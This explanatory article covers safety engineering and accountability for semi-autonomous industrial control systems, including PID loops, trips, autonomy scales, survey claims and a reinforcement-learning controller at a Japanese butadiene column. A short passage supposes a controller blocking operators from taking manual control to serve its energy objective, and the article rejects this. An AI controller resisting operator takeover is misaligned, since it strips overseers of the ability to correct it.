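# Safety engineering and accountability for semi-autonomous industrial control systems

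## What controls a factory or process plant today?

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, software and actuators that runs a physical production process, such as an oil refinery or a line of machine tools. Factories and process plants have run largely automatically for decades, with controllers following rules that engineers wrote in advance and a person supervising them from a control room. Some plants now let learned controllers choose some of their own actions, and researchers are testing large language models to plan recovery from faults. These semi-autonomous systems raise problems of safety engineering, which is the work of keeping a plant from harming people and its surroundings, and of accountability, which concerns who answers for any harm that still occurs.

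### One control loop

In a simple control system, a tank receives liquid through an inlet valve while a pump draws it off at the bottom, and the level should stay at a target, or setpoint, of 3.0 m. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which subtracts it from the setpoint, calculates a correction and sends a command to an actuator, here the motor that moves the valve. Moving the valve changes the flow and therefore the level, and the next reading starts the cycle again. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this a closed loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) because the output of the process affects its input. In an open loop, the settings stay where someone put them, regardless of the level.

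The usual rule for working out the correction is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give it as

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where e is the error (setpoint minus reading), u is the command to the valve, and Kp, Ki and Kd are gains, numbers that an engineer tunes for the particular loop. In words, the controller corrects in proportion to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change.

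The proportional term alone leaves a lasting error. If the pump starts to draw off more liquid, the inlet valve has to stay wider open than before, and a purely proportional controller holds it there only while some error remains, so the level settles slightly below its target. A higher gain shrinks this error but can make the loop unstable. In one simple process that Åström and Murray analyze, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50%, 33% and 17% of a step change uncorrected, and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8.

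Integral action removes the gap by adjusting the valve according to the running total of the error. While any error remains, that total keeps changing and the valve keeps moving, so the level and the valve can both come to rest only where the error is zero. This holds without a model of the tank, whereas presetting the valve to the right position requires precise knowledge of the process, which engineers seldom have.

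The derivative term acts on a prediction of the error, made by extending its current trend in a straight line. It also amplifies measurement noise, so many plants leave it out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, where 94.4% of controllers used only the proportional and integral terms and 3.7% used all three terms. An older survey, from 2002, found that 97% of regulatory controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills used PID.

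These calculations all depend on the sensor reading, which can be wrong. If the level sensor sticks at 2.9 m, the error stays at 0.1 m, the integral keeps growing, the valve opens fully and the tank fills. A leaking tank could produce the same readings, so the loop can't distinguish a stuck sensor from a leak.

### From the loop to the production plan

A large site can have thousands of controllers. In a factory that makes discrete goods, control loops and sequences of steps often run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), computers that store instructions for logic, timing, counting and PID control. A refinery or chemical plant more often has a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to local controllers around the site. Distributing control this way limits what one fault can disable. A DCS can also contain PLCs, and some factories use a DCS.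 NIST describes one in a parts factory, with a supervisory controller for each manufacturing cell and, inside the cell, separate controllers for the machine that works the part and the robot that handles the stock.

Process plants commonly run model predictive control (MPC) above the loops. The software uses a model of the process to forecast how levels, temperatures and flows would respond to different sequences of moves. It picks the best-scoring sequence that stays within stated constraints, carries out the first move, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. Unlike a PID loop, which responds to its own error, MPC can slow the feed to one vessel now because it forecasts that the vessel downstream would otherwise reach its limit in twenty minutes.

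*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the layers of control in a process plant. At the top, planning and scheduling set what the plant should make over long periods. Real-time optimisation uses that plan and the plant's measurements to find the most economical operating point, which it passes down as setpoints. MPC steers the process towards those setpoints, and the PID loops at the bottom carry out the moves within seconds and absorb fast disturbances. Åström and Murray observe that the performance of the whole system depends critically on its PID controllers, even with sophisticated layers above them.

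Machine learning can enter this hierarchy at more than one level. A learned system can replace the MPC, or it can supply setpoints in place of the real-time optimiser. Either way, the PID loops below can stay as they are. A learned controller that moves the valves directly is a bigger change, because it replaces the PID loops, which are the layer engineers understand best.

The control-room operator works alongside the control hierarchy and can intervene at most of its levels. From a set of screens, the operator watches the process, changes setpoints, and can put a loop into manual mode to work the valve directly. The operator also has to handle any situation the engineers did not foresee.

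### Ordinary control and protection

Everything described so far exists mainly to make product. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major-accident hazards, gives economics as the primary reason for installing process control. Other equipment is meant to prevent an accident when that control fails.

An alarm is the mildest safeguard because it only warns the operator. The operator then has to notice it, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) points out that an operator on a well-run site may never have met the situation before, and may not know the right response without regular drills.

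An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds, without anyone having to intervene. For example, it can stop a press from closing while its guard is open, whatever the operator or the controller commands. A trip forces an action, such as shutting a valve, once the process has passed a limit. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless the company can justify it. A self-resetting trip could let the plant restart with the same fault.

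Where the hazard is serious enough, as in refineries and chemical and nuclear plants, a safety instrumented system carries out the trips. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a preset limit. This separation protects against the stuck level sensor, because a fault in that sensor does not affect a second sensor connected to a second valve. Designers used to keep safety instrumented systems physically apart from the rest of the control system, with no connection between them. NIST notes that some modern products let the two communicate, or combine them in one device.

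Relief devices work without software or electricity. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure in the vessel overcomes the spring. A bund (a wall around the tank) holds any liquid that escapes.

Each of these safeguards counts as a protection layer only if it can stop the accident on its own, and that independence is easy to lose. Two trips may share a power supply or a cable route, or the same maintenance crew may calibrate both sensors wrongly. One fault then disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. It helps to separate the safeguards physically and to use a different technology for each. HSE says a company's risk assessment should treat failure of the ordinary control system as part of what starts the accident, and not also count that system as a defence.

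### Stopping a machine, stopping a reactor

The safe state is the condition a process should go to when people lose control of it. For most factory machines, that means stopping. Cutting the power to a conveyor or a lathe stops the motion and removes the danger, and half-finished parts can be left where they are. There are exceptions, such as a robot arm that needs a brake to keep from dropping its load.

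A continuous process plant has no such pause. Material flows through it day and night, often hot, under pressure and in the middle of a reaction. Exothermic reactions, which give off heat, are especially difficult to control because the heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off more heat. Cutting the power to such a reactor stops the cooling pump and the stirrer, but the chemicals keep reacting. HSE therefore distinguishes passive protective actions, such as isolating the plant or removing power, from active ones that someone or something must sustain, such as emergency cooling or injecting an inhibitor to slow the reaction. Active protection depends on reliable supplies of water, electricity and chemicals.

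Safety also depends on measuring the right variable. If the blades fall off a stirrer, heat transfer worsens and the reaction may run away, but the shaft keeps turning and the speed sensor's reading stays normal. HSE recommends measuring the torque on the shaft, which reveals the loss of the blades.

Even stopping the flow into a storage tank carries risk, because closing a valve quickly on moving fuel can send a pressure surge back through the pipework. The flexible hoses between ship and shore are especially vulnerable. The HSE fuel-storage standards make the terminal's owner responsible for warning the shipping company that an automatic shutdown may happen at any time.

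The difference between a factory and a process plant matters for any controller that people want to be able to switch off. Switching off the controller can be a complete shutdown plan for a conveyor, but on a reactor something else has to take over the cooling. The distinction is not absolute, since a car factory has paint ovens and a drug maker runs reactions in batches.

### An invented tank

Later calculations use an invented plant that is simple enough to calculate by hand. It is an upright tank of flammable liquid with a cross-section of 10 m². The maximum net inflow (inflow minus what the pump draws off) is 0.005 m³/s. This adds 0.3 m³ per minute, which raises the level by 0.03 m.

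| Point on the tank | Height | Time from normal level at the greatest net inflow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal level | 3.0 m | 0 |
| High alarm | 4.0 m | 33 minutes |
| Automatic trip | 4.5 m | 50 minutes |
| Overflow | 5.0 m | 67 minutes |

The operator therefore has about 17 minutes between the alarm and the trip. If the trip also fails, liquid spills about 17 minutes later. The trip has its own sensor and shut-off valve. Real tanks have similar separate systems. *Buncefield*, the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's account of a 2005 accident at an English fuel depot, describes a tank with a gauge for the staff and an independent high-level switch to stop the filling.

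These heights give the operator a generous amount of time. *Lessons on overfill protection*, from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, recommends that companies set alarm levels from the pumping rate and the response time, so that operators have enough time to act. The HSE fuel-storage standards include a worked example of this for a 20 m tank that holds 10,000 m³ and fills at up to 1,200 m³ an hour. Its level rises 0.04 m a minute, slightly faster than in the invented tank. The trip is 0.08 m below the top, two minutes from overflow. The alarm is 0.2 m below the trip, which leaves the operator five minutes to act before the trip, less than in the invented tank.

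### What "semi-autonomous" means

In a semi-autonomous plant, the control system decides some actions itself, while people still set the objective and limits and can stop it.

Automatic operation alone does not make a system autonomous. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) gives the example of a thermostat, whose explicit controller serves a fixed set of goals. In a complex process with many such devices, human operators supply the autonomy. For particle accelerators, which also run from control rooms, *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (2026) describes a level of "conditional automation" at which feedback and self-correction maintain performance under stable conditions, and the machine needs operators only when its goals or boundary conditions change. The power to stop fits a level in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) at which a system has continuous full autonomy under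 constraints and a human can override it.

MPC is a borderline case. It already chooses moves that no engineer listed, within limits that people set, so it might meet the definition if read literally. It differs from the newer systems mostly in where its behaviour comes from. Engineers specify the model, the score and the constraints of an MPC, and they can rerun the calculation to find out why it chose a particular move. A reinforcement learning controller acquires a rule that nobody wrote down, through trial against a numerical reward during training.

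In undated guidance, HSE calls the use of a learning system for direct process control "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. The guidance describes parts of the main international standard for electronic safety systems as still in draft, so "novel" reflects an older state of the art, but the request for a risk assessment is still relevant.

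## What would it mean for a plant to pursue goals beyond its instructions?

Automation and autonomy have no agreed boundary. In *Industrial autonomous systems*, Müller, Müller and colleagues (2021) found two main uses of the word "autonomy" in about 200 publications. The older use dates from a 1978 scale of automation and means only that no person intervenes. By that standard, the tank's PID loop is autonomous. The narrower use, which they adopt, covers a technical system with a defined scope that achieves its set objectives systematically, without outside intervention, in uncertain conditions. In their factory example, a mobile robot carries sheet-metal parts to a welding machine. If someone moves the parts warehouse, the robot detects the new position and adapts.

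The chemical manufacturer Evonik and the automation supplier Siemens, which announced a joint project on autonomous plants in March 2026, use a less strict definition. In Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, an Evonik executive defines autonomy as a plant's ability to run, optimise and adapt its operations safely and efficiently "with minimal human intervention", with support from self-learning systems. A plant whose operators sometimes have to take over can meet this definition, but Müller and colleagues, who require operation without human intervention, would call it intelligent automation. Baldea, Georgiou and colleagues, in *From automated to autonomous process operations*, likewise treat the fully autonomous chemical plant as something the industry has yet to achieve.

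Other definitions are based on the system's behaviour rather than the operator's workload. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, contrasts an autonomous system with an automaton, which follows predefined logic in a predictable environment. An autonomous system has some freedom to reason and adapt while it runs, but only within the role its designers gave it. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, calls a system automated if engineers know for sure how it will behave in a given situation, and autonomous if they don't. Under this definition, a controller becomes less autonomous as engineers come to understand it, which is odd, but the definition does explain why autonomy is a safety problem.

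### Four meanings, on one tank

A plant could go "beyond its instructions" in four ways, and the invented tank can illustrate each of them.

In the mildest case, people fix the setpoint at 3.0 m and the controller calculates how far to open the inlet valve. PID and MPC already do this, as does a learned controller that routinely operates two valves on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan.

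A system can also choose its own setpoint to meet an objective such as a lower electricity bill. A fuller tank gives the outlet pump slightly more pressure at its inlet, so a variable-speed pump needs less electricity to deliver the same flow. If the system only has to keep the level below the 4.0 m alarm, it will raise the level to, say, 3.8 m. This breaks no rule, but at the greatest net inflow the tank would now reach the alarm level in about 7 minutes instead of 33, and overflow in 40 minutes instead of 67.

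Industrial plants also use software to choose setpoints. Real-time optimisers do this with engineers' models, and AI has started to do it too. *From control loop to learning system*, a trend report from the process-industry trade fair ACHEMA, describes AI agents at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia that continuously adjust temperature, solvent concentration and circulation rates, within limits, as the raw gas changes.

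Trading one objective against another is harder because somebody has to decide what each is worth. Suppose the higher setpoint saves €20 of electricity a day but gives up 0.8 m of empty space, which could hold 27 minutes of inflow if the pump stopped. On one day in 200, losing those minutes would force the unit upstream to shut down. If a shutdown costs €2,000, the expected loss is €10 a day and 3.8 m is the better choice. If it costs €10,000, the expected loss is €50 a day and the tank should stay at 3.0 m. The system can do this calculation, but it can't derive the cost of a shutdown from the level readings. If the possible harm is an injury, the company has to decide whether to allow any trade at all.

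People already make such trade-offs, sometimes badly. A Schneider Electric manager quoted in *Global Autonomous Adoption* (Soyka, 2026) says an operator may ignore certain alarms to avoid missing a production target. He suggests that an autonomous system would deal with the alarms and still meet or exceed the target. Sometimes it might, but when dealing with the alarms would mean missing the target, the system needs a priority that someone has set.

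Optimisers that balance objectives using weights chosen by engineers are ordinary technology. Systems that set or revise those weights themselves, across a whole plant and in changing conditions, are still mostly at the research stage. Moving a plant between operating modes is a more modest step, but Siemens' head of process automation described even that to Chemical Processing as a capability of future systems. A possible exception is a Covestro production line in Dormagen, Germany, where, according to ACHEMA, an AI has managed everything from order acceptance to logistics since June 2024. Delivery dates and production costs must sometimes conflict there, but ACHEMA does not say whether staff or software decide which takes priority.

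Finally, a system could adopt an objective that nobody gave it, which would count as a fault. Müller and colleagues allow an autonomous system to set instrumental goals, meaning steps towards its objectives, but not to change the objectives. Emptying the tank a little before a large delivery is an instrumental goal, but keeping it full for a purpose unrelated to anything the company asked for would serve a new objective.

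This distinction still allows some behaviour a company would want to exclude. Suppose operators tend to switch the loop to manual when the level passes 3.7 m, and manual running uses more electricity. Preventing the switch would then serve the energy objective, so it would qualify as an instrumental goal, although hardly any company would accept it. The operator's power to take over therefore has to be a separate constraint. A badly written objective can also produce unwanted behaviour without the system having acquired a new final goal.

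### What a goal-choosing system needs

A system that chooses setpoints or trades one objective against another first needs a trustworthy estimate of the plant's state. For the tank, it could check the level sensor against the flow meters. If the meters show the maximum net inflow for ten minutes, the level should rise by 0.3 m, so a reading that stays at 2.9 m is suspect. This check can detect that something is wrong, but it can't distinguish a stuck sensor from a leak.

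Many plants lack the data for even this kind of cross-check. The head of one industrial software company told Chemical Processing that many of his customers still use paper, binders and walkie-talkies. Where digital data exist, according to ACHEMA, a pressure reading is of little use until the system also has its unit, measuring point and limits, and the plant's operating state. Engineers still assemble most of this information separately for each project, which makes a successful installation expensive to copy.

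The system also needs a model of consequences, so that it can compare actions before taking one. For the tank, one line of arithmetic is enough. For a refinery unit, the model may be a digital twin, a simulation of the particular plant that is continually updated with its live data. Xia lists dependence on precise digital representations as a limitation of his own language-model systems. An imprecise model is most dangerous under conditions in which the plant has seldom operated, because few measurements are available to correct it.

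Someone has to write down the plant's objective and its constraints. "Minimise electricity and stay below 4.0 m" left out the operator's need for time. Adding "keep at least 20 minutes between the setpoint and the alarm at the greatest net inflow" lowers the highest permitted setpoint to 3.4 m. Experienced operators keep to many such limits without having stated them. Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz argue in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* that human cognitive input is still critical to running process plants and that replicating it remains a key challenge.

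The system needs a way to plan the sequence of actions that will achieve the objective. Model predictive control does this well while the plant runs in one mode. Start-ups, shutdowns and faults need a different kind of plan, with steps in a fixed order and conditions to check between them. Companies can program the procedures they know in advance. Researchers are testing whether language-model agents can plan for situations that no procedure covers.

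Whether a control system can act on its own depends on what the plant permits as well as on the software. An advisory system displays "raise the setpoint to 3.4 m" and waits for the operator to accept, whereas a closed-loop system makes the change itself. According to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*, Evonik starts new functions in observing or advisory mode before letting them act within safety boundaries. ACHEMA says plants also need clear rules on who takes over when the system makes a mistake, and it expects the safety instrumented system to stay a separate layer outside the AI's control.

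The last requirement is a fallback. If the optimiser on the tank fails, the PID loop can hold the last safe setpoint or return to 3.0 m. Failed instruments are a harder case because the PID loop depends on them too. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, describes an imaginary chemical company that automates its plant in stages. The company extends its fallback strategies to cover the loss of key instruments only in the last stage, by switching to backup sensors or changing the control mode. A unit that already runs largely by itself seems to need that protection sooner. In many plants the fallback is the operator, and Xia accepts that his systems still need people to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

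### ARC's maturity scale

The industry often measures progress with a scale from ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research and consulting firm.

| Level | Name | What happens at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | People make every decision and do all the work. |
| 1 | Operations assistance | Technology supplies information that helps people decide. |
| 2 | Regulatory automation | Control loops, such as PID, hold setpoints. |
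| 3 | Advanced regulatory | The system handles exceptions that engineers foresaw, such as pushing a part-filled bottle off a labelling line. People deal with the rest. |
| 4 | Select autonomy | The system acts alone in certain situations, such as switching to a standby pump before the first one fails. People repair the pump and restore normal operation. |
| 5 | Full autonomy | People may not need to intervene at all, as with driverless trucks in a mine. |

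ARC notes that parts of one plant are likely to be at different levels, so a single number for a whole company is an average over very different equipment.

The scale measures the extent to which a plant can run without people, not whether it pursues goals. Engineers could program the switch to a standby pump as fixed logic, and the plant would still reach Level 4 for that situation. The driverless trucks at Level 5 still take the ore where someone has told them to. A system that chooses its own setpoints under constant supervision might get a lower rating, although it decides more about how the plant runs.

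Litjens and colleagues, writing for WIB and NAMUR, two associations of companies that use process automation, find ARC's descriptions too general to guide a project. They define the upper levels more strictly. At Level 3, selected units are semi-autonomous and people intervene outside defined operating conditions. At Level 4, selected units must run by themselves from one planned shutdown to the next, so a pump that switches itself over would not be enough. At Level 5, every unit must do this, and equipment breakdowns cause no unexpected stops.

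### Is the industry already 70% autonomous?

In March 2026 Schneider Electric, which sells automation systems, released a survey of 400 senior energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries. The company's *Global Study Shows Energy Industry Ramping Up Investment in Autonomous Operations* (2026) quotes a vice president as saying that organisations "already report operating at 70% autonomy". Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* explains that the figure comes from respondents' average rating of their organisations on ARC's scale, 3.52, which is about 70% of 5. They aim to reach 4.02 by 2030.

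The percentage has no clear meaning because ARC's levels are an ordered list of descriptions, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. By the same conversion, a plant with only ordinary PID loops would be 40% autonomous.

The distribution behind the average is also strange. Gear Technology India's *Schneider Electric Releases Global Autonomous Maturity Report* gives the share of "fully autonomous" organisations as 31% worldwide, 25% in Europe and 8% in the United Kingdom. Pune Prahar's *India emerges as one of the most advanced markets for autonomous energy* (2026) gives 48% for India. If "fully autonomous" means Level 5, 31% of respondents claim to have reached a stage where people may not need to intervene at all. The other 69% must then average about 2.9 to produce the overall 3.52.

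These are executives' ratings of their own companies. In its report on the British results, Automation Magazine writes that 8% of organisations "describe themselves" as fully autonomous. An executive has reasons to rate the company generously and may be thinking of its best unit. The publisher also has products to sell to companies that fear falling behind.

Other evidence suggests a lower level. ACHEMA reports that most participants polled at NAMUR's user conference in November 2025 placed themselves at Level 2 of a similar five-level scale. These were also self-ratings, and the participants may have come from a different mix of countries, but automation users are closer to the equipment than senior executives are. Another Schneider Electric release, about the Middle East, describes the global energy sector as typically at Level 1 or 2 and still reliant on manual decisions, which is hard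 to reconcile with the company's own average of 3.52.

The survey is better evidence of what executives want. Almost a third called autonomy a critical priority for the next five years, and fewer than 5% called it a low priority. Their average target for 2030 is only about Level 4, though a Schneider Electric executive told Soyka that the technology exists for companies to reach full autonomy by then.

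### Where Experion Cognition belongs

Experion Cognition, an AI platform built onto Honeywell's existing distributed control system, shows how much a rating depends on the evidence for it. Honeywell announced in June 2026 that it had demonstrated a live proof of concept at the Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The plant owner's chief operating officer called it an industry first for autonomous AI operations in petrochemicals.

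The measured result is more modest. Industry EMEA's *Honeywell Launches Experion Cognition Platform* reports that one module, the Operations Assistant, predicted abnormal conditions and alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in several industrial pilots, which gave staff time to act. A function that only informs people and leaves them to act belongs at Level 1, even if the control loops beneath it are at Level 2 or 3.

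The extra minutes could still be valuable. On the hypothetical tank, they would give the operator 22 to 27 minutes before the trip instead of 17. But no AI is needed to predict the level of a tank that fills at a steady rate, so the module would be worth having only if it helped on units where many variables interact. An average lead time also doesn't show how many alarms the module missed or how often it predicted one that never came.

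Industry EMEA adds that in advanced configurations the platform changes setpoints itself before the plant reaches an emergency trip. If it did so reliably and without approval, it would reach Level 4 for those situations. But the statement comes from background material that the site's editor wrote with AI assistance, separately from Honeywell's news release. The account of the Ruwais demonstration lists no action that the software took on its own.

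## How do learning controllers run part of a plant, and how well?

The learned controller at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi has operated its two valves since early 2022, and a fairly long public record covers its development. It learned its control rule by reinforcement learning, in which software discovers by trial and error which actions raise a numerical reward.

### Learning to fill a tank

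In a simple example, engineers at Yokogawa, a Japanese automation supplier, applied reinforcement learning to a small rig they built with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The rig, described in Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, has three water tanks, one above another. A pump feeds the top tank through a valve, and the water runs down through the middle tank to the bottom one. The task is to keep the bottom tank 30% full, which is difficult by hand because water takes time to reach it.

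The state is what the controller can observe, here the three levels, two flows and the valve's position. An action is one of five moves, which change the valve's opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. The reward after each move is

R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level in the bottom tank, in percent. It is 3 at the target, 2 when the level is ten points off and 0 when the tank is empty. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and learning means changing the policy so that the total reward grows. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99 and the rig's two-second steps, a reward one minute ahead counts for 74% of an immediate one.

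Each trial started with the bottom tank empty and lasted 200 steps, after which the software updated its policy. After 30 trials, or about four hours, the software opened the valve fully at the start and began to close it before the level reached 30%. Nobody had programmed the early closing, which earns more reward because the level spends more of the trial near the target.

The learned controller brought the level to within 5% of the target in 82 seconds, while a PID loop took 208 seconds. The PID loop then held the level closer to the target, averaging 29.96% against the learned controller's 31.36%. The engineers had tuned the PID loop by a rule from 1942 that tends to produce overshoot, so a gentler tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed. When the learned controller received one set of readings per step instead of four, ten training runs gave widely different results and the level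 never settled reliably. Four consecutive sets probably helped because they show which way the level is moving.

### A reward for a distillation column

Nobody can empty a production unit 30 times to let software practise, so the training normally takes place in a simulator. The reward is also harder to write. A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point, using heat, often from steam, to boil the mixture at the bottom. A wandering liquid level can spoil the product, and steam costs money. An invented reward for such a column could be

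r = −(e² + 10v + 0.5S)

Here e is the level's distance from its target, divided by 5 percentage points. The term v is the amount by which impurity exceeds its limit, in tenths of a percentage point, and is zero while the product meets its specification. S is the steam flow in tonnes per hour. Because e is squared, small deviations add little penalty and large ones add much more.

| Operating condition | e | v | S | Reward |
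|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level on target, product within specification | 0 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| Level 5 points off, product within specification | 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Level on target, impurity 0.1 points over the limit | 0 | 1 | 4 | −12 |

With these weights, training would produce a controller that keeps the product pure but lets the level drift when this saves enough steam. If the engineer cut the weight on impurity from 10 to 1, making impure product would score −3, better than either alternative, and the controller would learn to do that even though the software had no fault.

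Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, quoted by Yokogawa (2023), calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. It is also the part for which engineers have the least guidance. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out that a plant's staff can put a price on electricity and gas, but not directly on a temperature shortfall or machine wear. In the factory trial they analyse, the engineers used the existing rule-based controller as a reference for weighting these factors in the reward function.

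### The comparison with model predictive control

MPC could use much the same score, and differs mainly in when the computation happens. MPC repeats its search before every move, while reinforcement learning does most of its computation during training and produces a policy that converts readings into moves very quickly. In *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes*, Zhu, Castillo and colleagues (2022) found that reinforcement learning controlled a simulated batch bioreactor and a simulated industrial polyol process about as well as MPC, with less computation during operation.

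MPC handles limits better, because an engineer can enter the impurity limit as a constraint. The reward above only applies a penalty for exceeding the limit, so the controller will exceed it if the steam saving is large enough. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) still describes hard constraints as a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. If the limit changes, MPC applies the new value at its next calculation, but a policy trained on the old one generally needs retraining.

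Reinforcement learning controllers trained in a simulator depend on a model of the plant, although suppliers often say they need none. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, for example, credits Yokogawa's software with finding control strategies "without predefined models" and then describes the high-fidelity plant simulator in which it trained. The simulator's errors pass into the policy, where they are harder to find than errors in an MPC model because engineers can't inspect a policy equation by equation and compare it with the plant.

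### How FKDPP learns

The software at Yokkaichi uses factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute introduced in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018).

Dynamic policy programming keeps a number, the preference P(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The controller chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(ηP), so actions with higher preferences come up more often, and the constant η sets how much more often. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) gives the update rule, which for a single observed step is

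P_new(s, a) = P(s, a) + r + γ·m(s′) − m(s)

where s′ is the state that follows and m is the average preference in a state, weighted by the probability of each action. An action's preference rises if its reward, plus the discounted prospects of the state it leads to, beats the average for the state the controller started from.

Suppose the level in the invented tank is too high, and closing the inlet valve a little earns −1, leaving it alone −2 and opening it −3. We ignore later rewards (γ = 0) and set η to 1 to keep the arithmetic short. All preferences start at zero, so the controller picks each move a third of the time. The first update changes the preferences to −1, −2 and −3, which raises the probability of closing to 67%. The second raises it to 87%. A method that always took the best-scoring action would have closed the valve 100% of the time after the first update.

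Changing the policy gradually helps when data are scarce. Takami and colleagues explain that the algorithm measures how far the new policy differs from the old one and keeps the difference small, which reduces the number of trials it needs. One misleading trial can therefore change the valve's behaviour only slightly.

The algorithm uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between two sets of readings, to estimate the preferences in a new state from its data on similar ones. It cannot look them up in a table, because each state consists of dozens of continuously varying measurements and the same combination hardly ever recurs.

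"Factorial" refers to the actions. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 joint moves and ten valves have almost 9.8 million. The controller must learn which of these are good, and *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics* (2025) describes it as well known that such combinations make learning less efficient. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), Zhu, Cui and colleagues factorise the action space so that the algorithm scores each actuator's moves separately. Ten valves then need 50 scores per state.

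Scoring each valve's moves separately can miss how the valves interact. Suppose opening either of two valves would correct a low level, but opening both would overshoot. Opening one is then a good move only if the other stays still, and separate scores can't represent that condition. The technique also saves little on a column with two valves (10 scores instead of 25). The saving matters more for the whole-plant control that Zhu, Cui and colleagues had in mind. In a commercial simulator of a vinyl acetate plant, a variant of FKDPP with a faster kernel approximation learned a stable policy without being given the plant's equations, and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller.

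Matching existing control in a simulator is a respectable result, but little reason to replace MPC where it works. The algorithm also has its own settings to tune. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022), a paper from its developers, offers a way to reduce that work. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that it needs only around 30 learning trials because Yokogawa built its knowledge of plant control into it. The engineers who prepared the problem therefore deserve some of the credit for its success.

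### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials needs very pure butadiene to make synthetic rubber. On one purification column at Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so that the column needed less steam. Rain and sudden changes in temperature upset the balance. Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recall trying and failing to automate the valves with the distributed control system and with advanced process control, a family of methods that includes MPC.

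The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR, and took almost a year and a half to reach closed-loop control. Engineers first built a dynamic simulator of the process from plant data and design information, and trained FKDPP in it. They then checked the trained controller against past operating records, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. According to Yokogawa (2022), the tests included whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. If the engineers found the controller's behaviour hard to explain, or the energy benefit unclear, they went back to training.

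For six months after that, the AI only suggested valve settings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The software then controlled the valves itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022, for 35 days (840 hours). During that time, operators never took over manually, and all product stayed within specification. Rule-based limits constrained the software's moves, and the plant's alarms and interlocks remained active.

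Operators could stop the AI and return to ordinary control at any time. During the 35 days, several of them phoned a manager to ask whether to stop it, because the AI was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were still nervous after half a year of suggestions, which points to a weakness of the advisory stage. Operators who enter only the settings they accept don't find out how the column would behave under the ones they refuse.

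The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for about a year, with outdoor temperatures varying by about 40 °C between seasons. Yokogawa reported 40% less steam use than under manual control, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. An ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's user conference that by 2026 the system had been in use for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. Control-room staff still monitor the column, as they would with PID. The controller holds the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff would like to reduce that to about 2%.

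This is a real achievement, but it is narrower than controlling "a chemical plant", as the headline of the 2022 announcement put it. The 40% figure is also narrower, because according to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, it is relative to the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses.

The baseline is also manual operation. A person who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes leaves long gaps between adjustments, and the plant's staff say that a human can't operate both valves at the same time. Any automatic controller that held the level would probably have saved some of that steam, though the failed attempts at automation suggest that such a controller was not easy to build. Only a side-by-side test against a well-tuned MPC could separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of continuous control.

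The evidence comes from the companies themselves. Yokogawa sells the software, based its 2022 claim of a world first on its own survey, and sponsored the Control Global article. Its accounts also conflict on whether the control model changed after a shutdown. The 2023 announcement cites as evidence of robustness that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. The later Yokogawa account says that a new version, "with even higher stability", went into use after a shutdown in April 2022. Unless these were different shutdowns, engineers revised the controller during the four years. That would be normal maintenance, but it would make the record weaker evidence that a trained policy can cope with a changed plant. How much four trouble-free years show about the risk of rare failures is a separate statistical question.

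### A gas plant and an operator dashboard

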